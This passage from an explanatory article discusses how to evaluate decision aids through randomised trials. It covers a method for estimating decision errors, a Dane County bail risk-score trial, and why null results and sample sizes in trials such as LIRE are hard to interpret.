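The evaluator never finds out how many of the 400 or 300 injections were needless. The method also works for people who consider one kind of error worse than the other. If a needless injection is *w* times as bad as a missed case, the change in harm is 30 − 70*w*, so the advice reduces harm when *w* is more than about 0.43.

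#### What the method assumes

The random assignment must be sound, and every case must have some chance of being assigned to either group. One case's assignment must not affect decisions about another, a condition that the learning at Penda would violate. The advice must also affect the outcome only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, because the person affected doesn't know whether the decision maker saw the advice.

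Single-blinding would be hard to guarantee for back pain. A doctor who reads that worn discs are common might reassure the patient, who then feels better whatever the treatment. Under this method, that improvement would look like a difference between the groups of patients.

The method's definition of an error is a more serious problem for disputed treatments. It treats everyone who would do badly without an injection as someone who should have had one, even if the injection wouldn't have helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, and say that using both requires stronger assumptions. If injections never help, all of them are needless, and the advice in the example prevented 100 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 40. The method therefore deals with the missing outcomes, but its users still have to judge whether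 the treatment works.

#### The bail trial

The team applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release each person on a signature or require cash bail. For a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk score based on age and criminal history. A decision was an error if the judge released someone on a signature who then missed court or committed a crime, or required cash from someone who would have done neither.

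The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge did not see it and 75.5% of cases where the judge did. The recommendations did not significantly change the error rate. Because the judge's decisions shifted so little, a large change in accuracy was unlikely. The researchers offered these interim results as an illustration of the method.

No group in the trial used the score in place of the judge, so the results could give only a range for how the score would have done alone. Suppose the judge required cash and the score recommended release in 50 of 1,000 cases. If all 50 people would have behaved well after release, the judge made 50 errors that the score would have avoided. If all 50 would have offended, the score would have made 50 errors that the judge avoided. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere within a range of 10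 percentage points, although having two randomised groups can narrow it. Even so, the results showed that the score alone would have required cash from more people who didn't need it.

### What a null result can mean

A trial that finds no difference in patient outcomes may have tested a useless aid, but there are other explanations, and most of them leave traces:

| Possible explanation | What the evaluator can check |
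|---|---|
| The aid changed few decisions | How far decisions differed between the groups |
| Patients did not receive the new treatment | Prescriptions, procedures and follow-up calls |
| Helpful and harmful changes cancelled out | Results for each kind of advice |
| Clinicians without the aid learned from it | Whether their decisions changed during the trial |
| The trial was too small | Whether the interval still includes a worthwhile benefit |
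| The outcome could not register the benefit | Whether it responds to treatments known to work |

The width of the confidence interval matters most. Neither LIRE nor the later AI Consult trial found a statistically significant effect on its main outcome, but LIRE ruled out a reduction in spine care of 3% or more, while the AI Consult result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase.

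Trials of patient outcomes are also likely to be least informative where an answer key is hardest to find. Experts often disagree about a treatment because its benefit is small or uncertain, and changing the decision then makes little difference to the average patient. In the review behind the BMJ guideline, the combined epidural reduced radicular pain by about 0.5 cm more than a sham. If pain scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, *d* is 0.2. An aid that changed one in ten decisions about this injection would have an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 39,000 people in each arm to detect it.

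For an aid that discourages injections, the evaluator could instead test whether patients do no worse with fewer procedures. This requires setting a margin in advance for how much worse would be acceptable. If the aid makes no real difference, about 1,570 people per arm would be enough to test a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. But that margin is less strict than it looks if the aid changes only one decision in ten, because an average loss of 0.1 could then mean that each affected patient loses a full standard deviation, or 2.5 cm on the pain scale. Ruling out a loss of 0.3 standard deviations for those patients requires a margin of 0.03, and the trial again needs about 17,400 people per arm.
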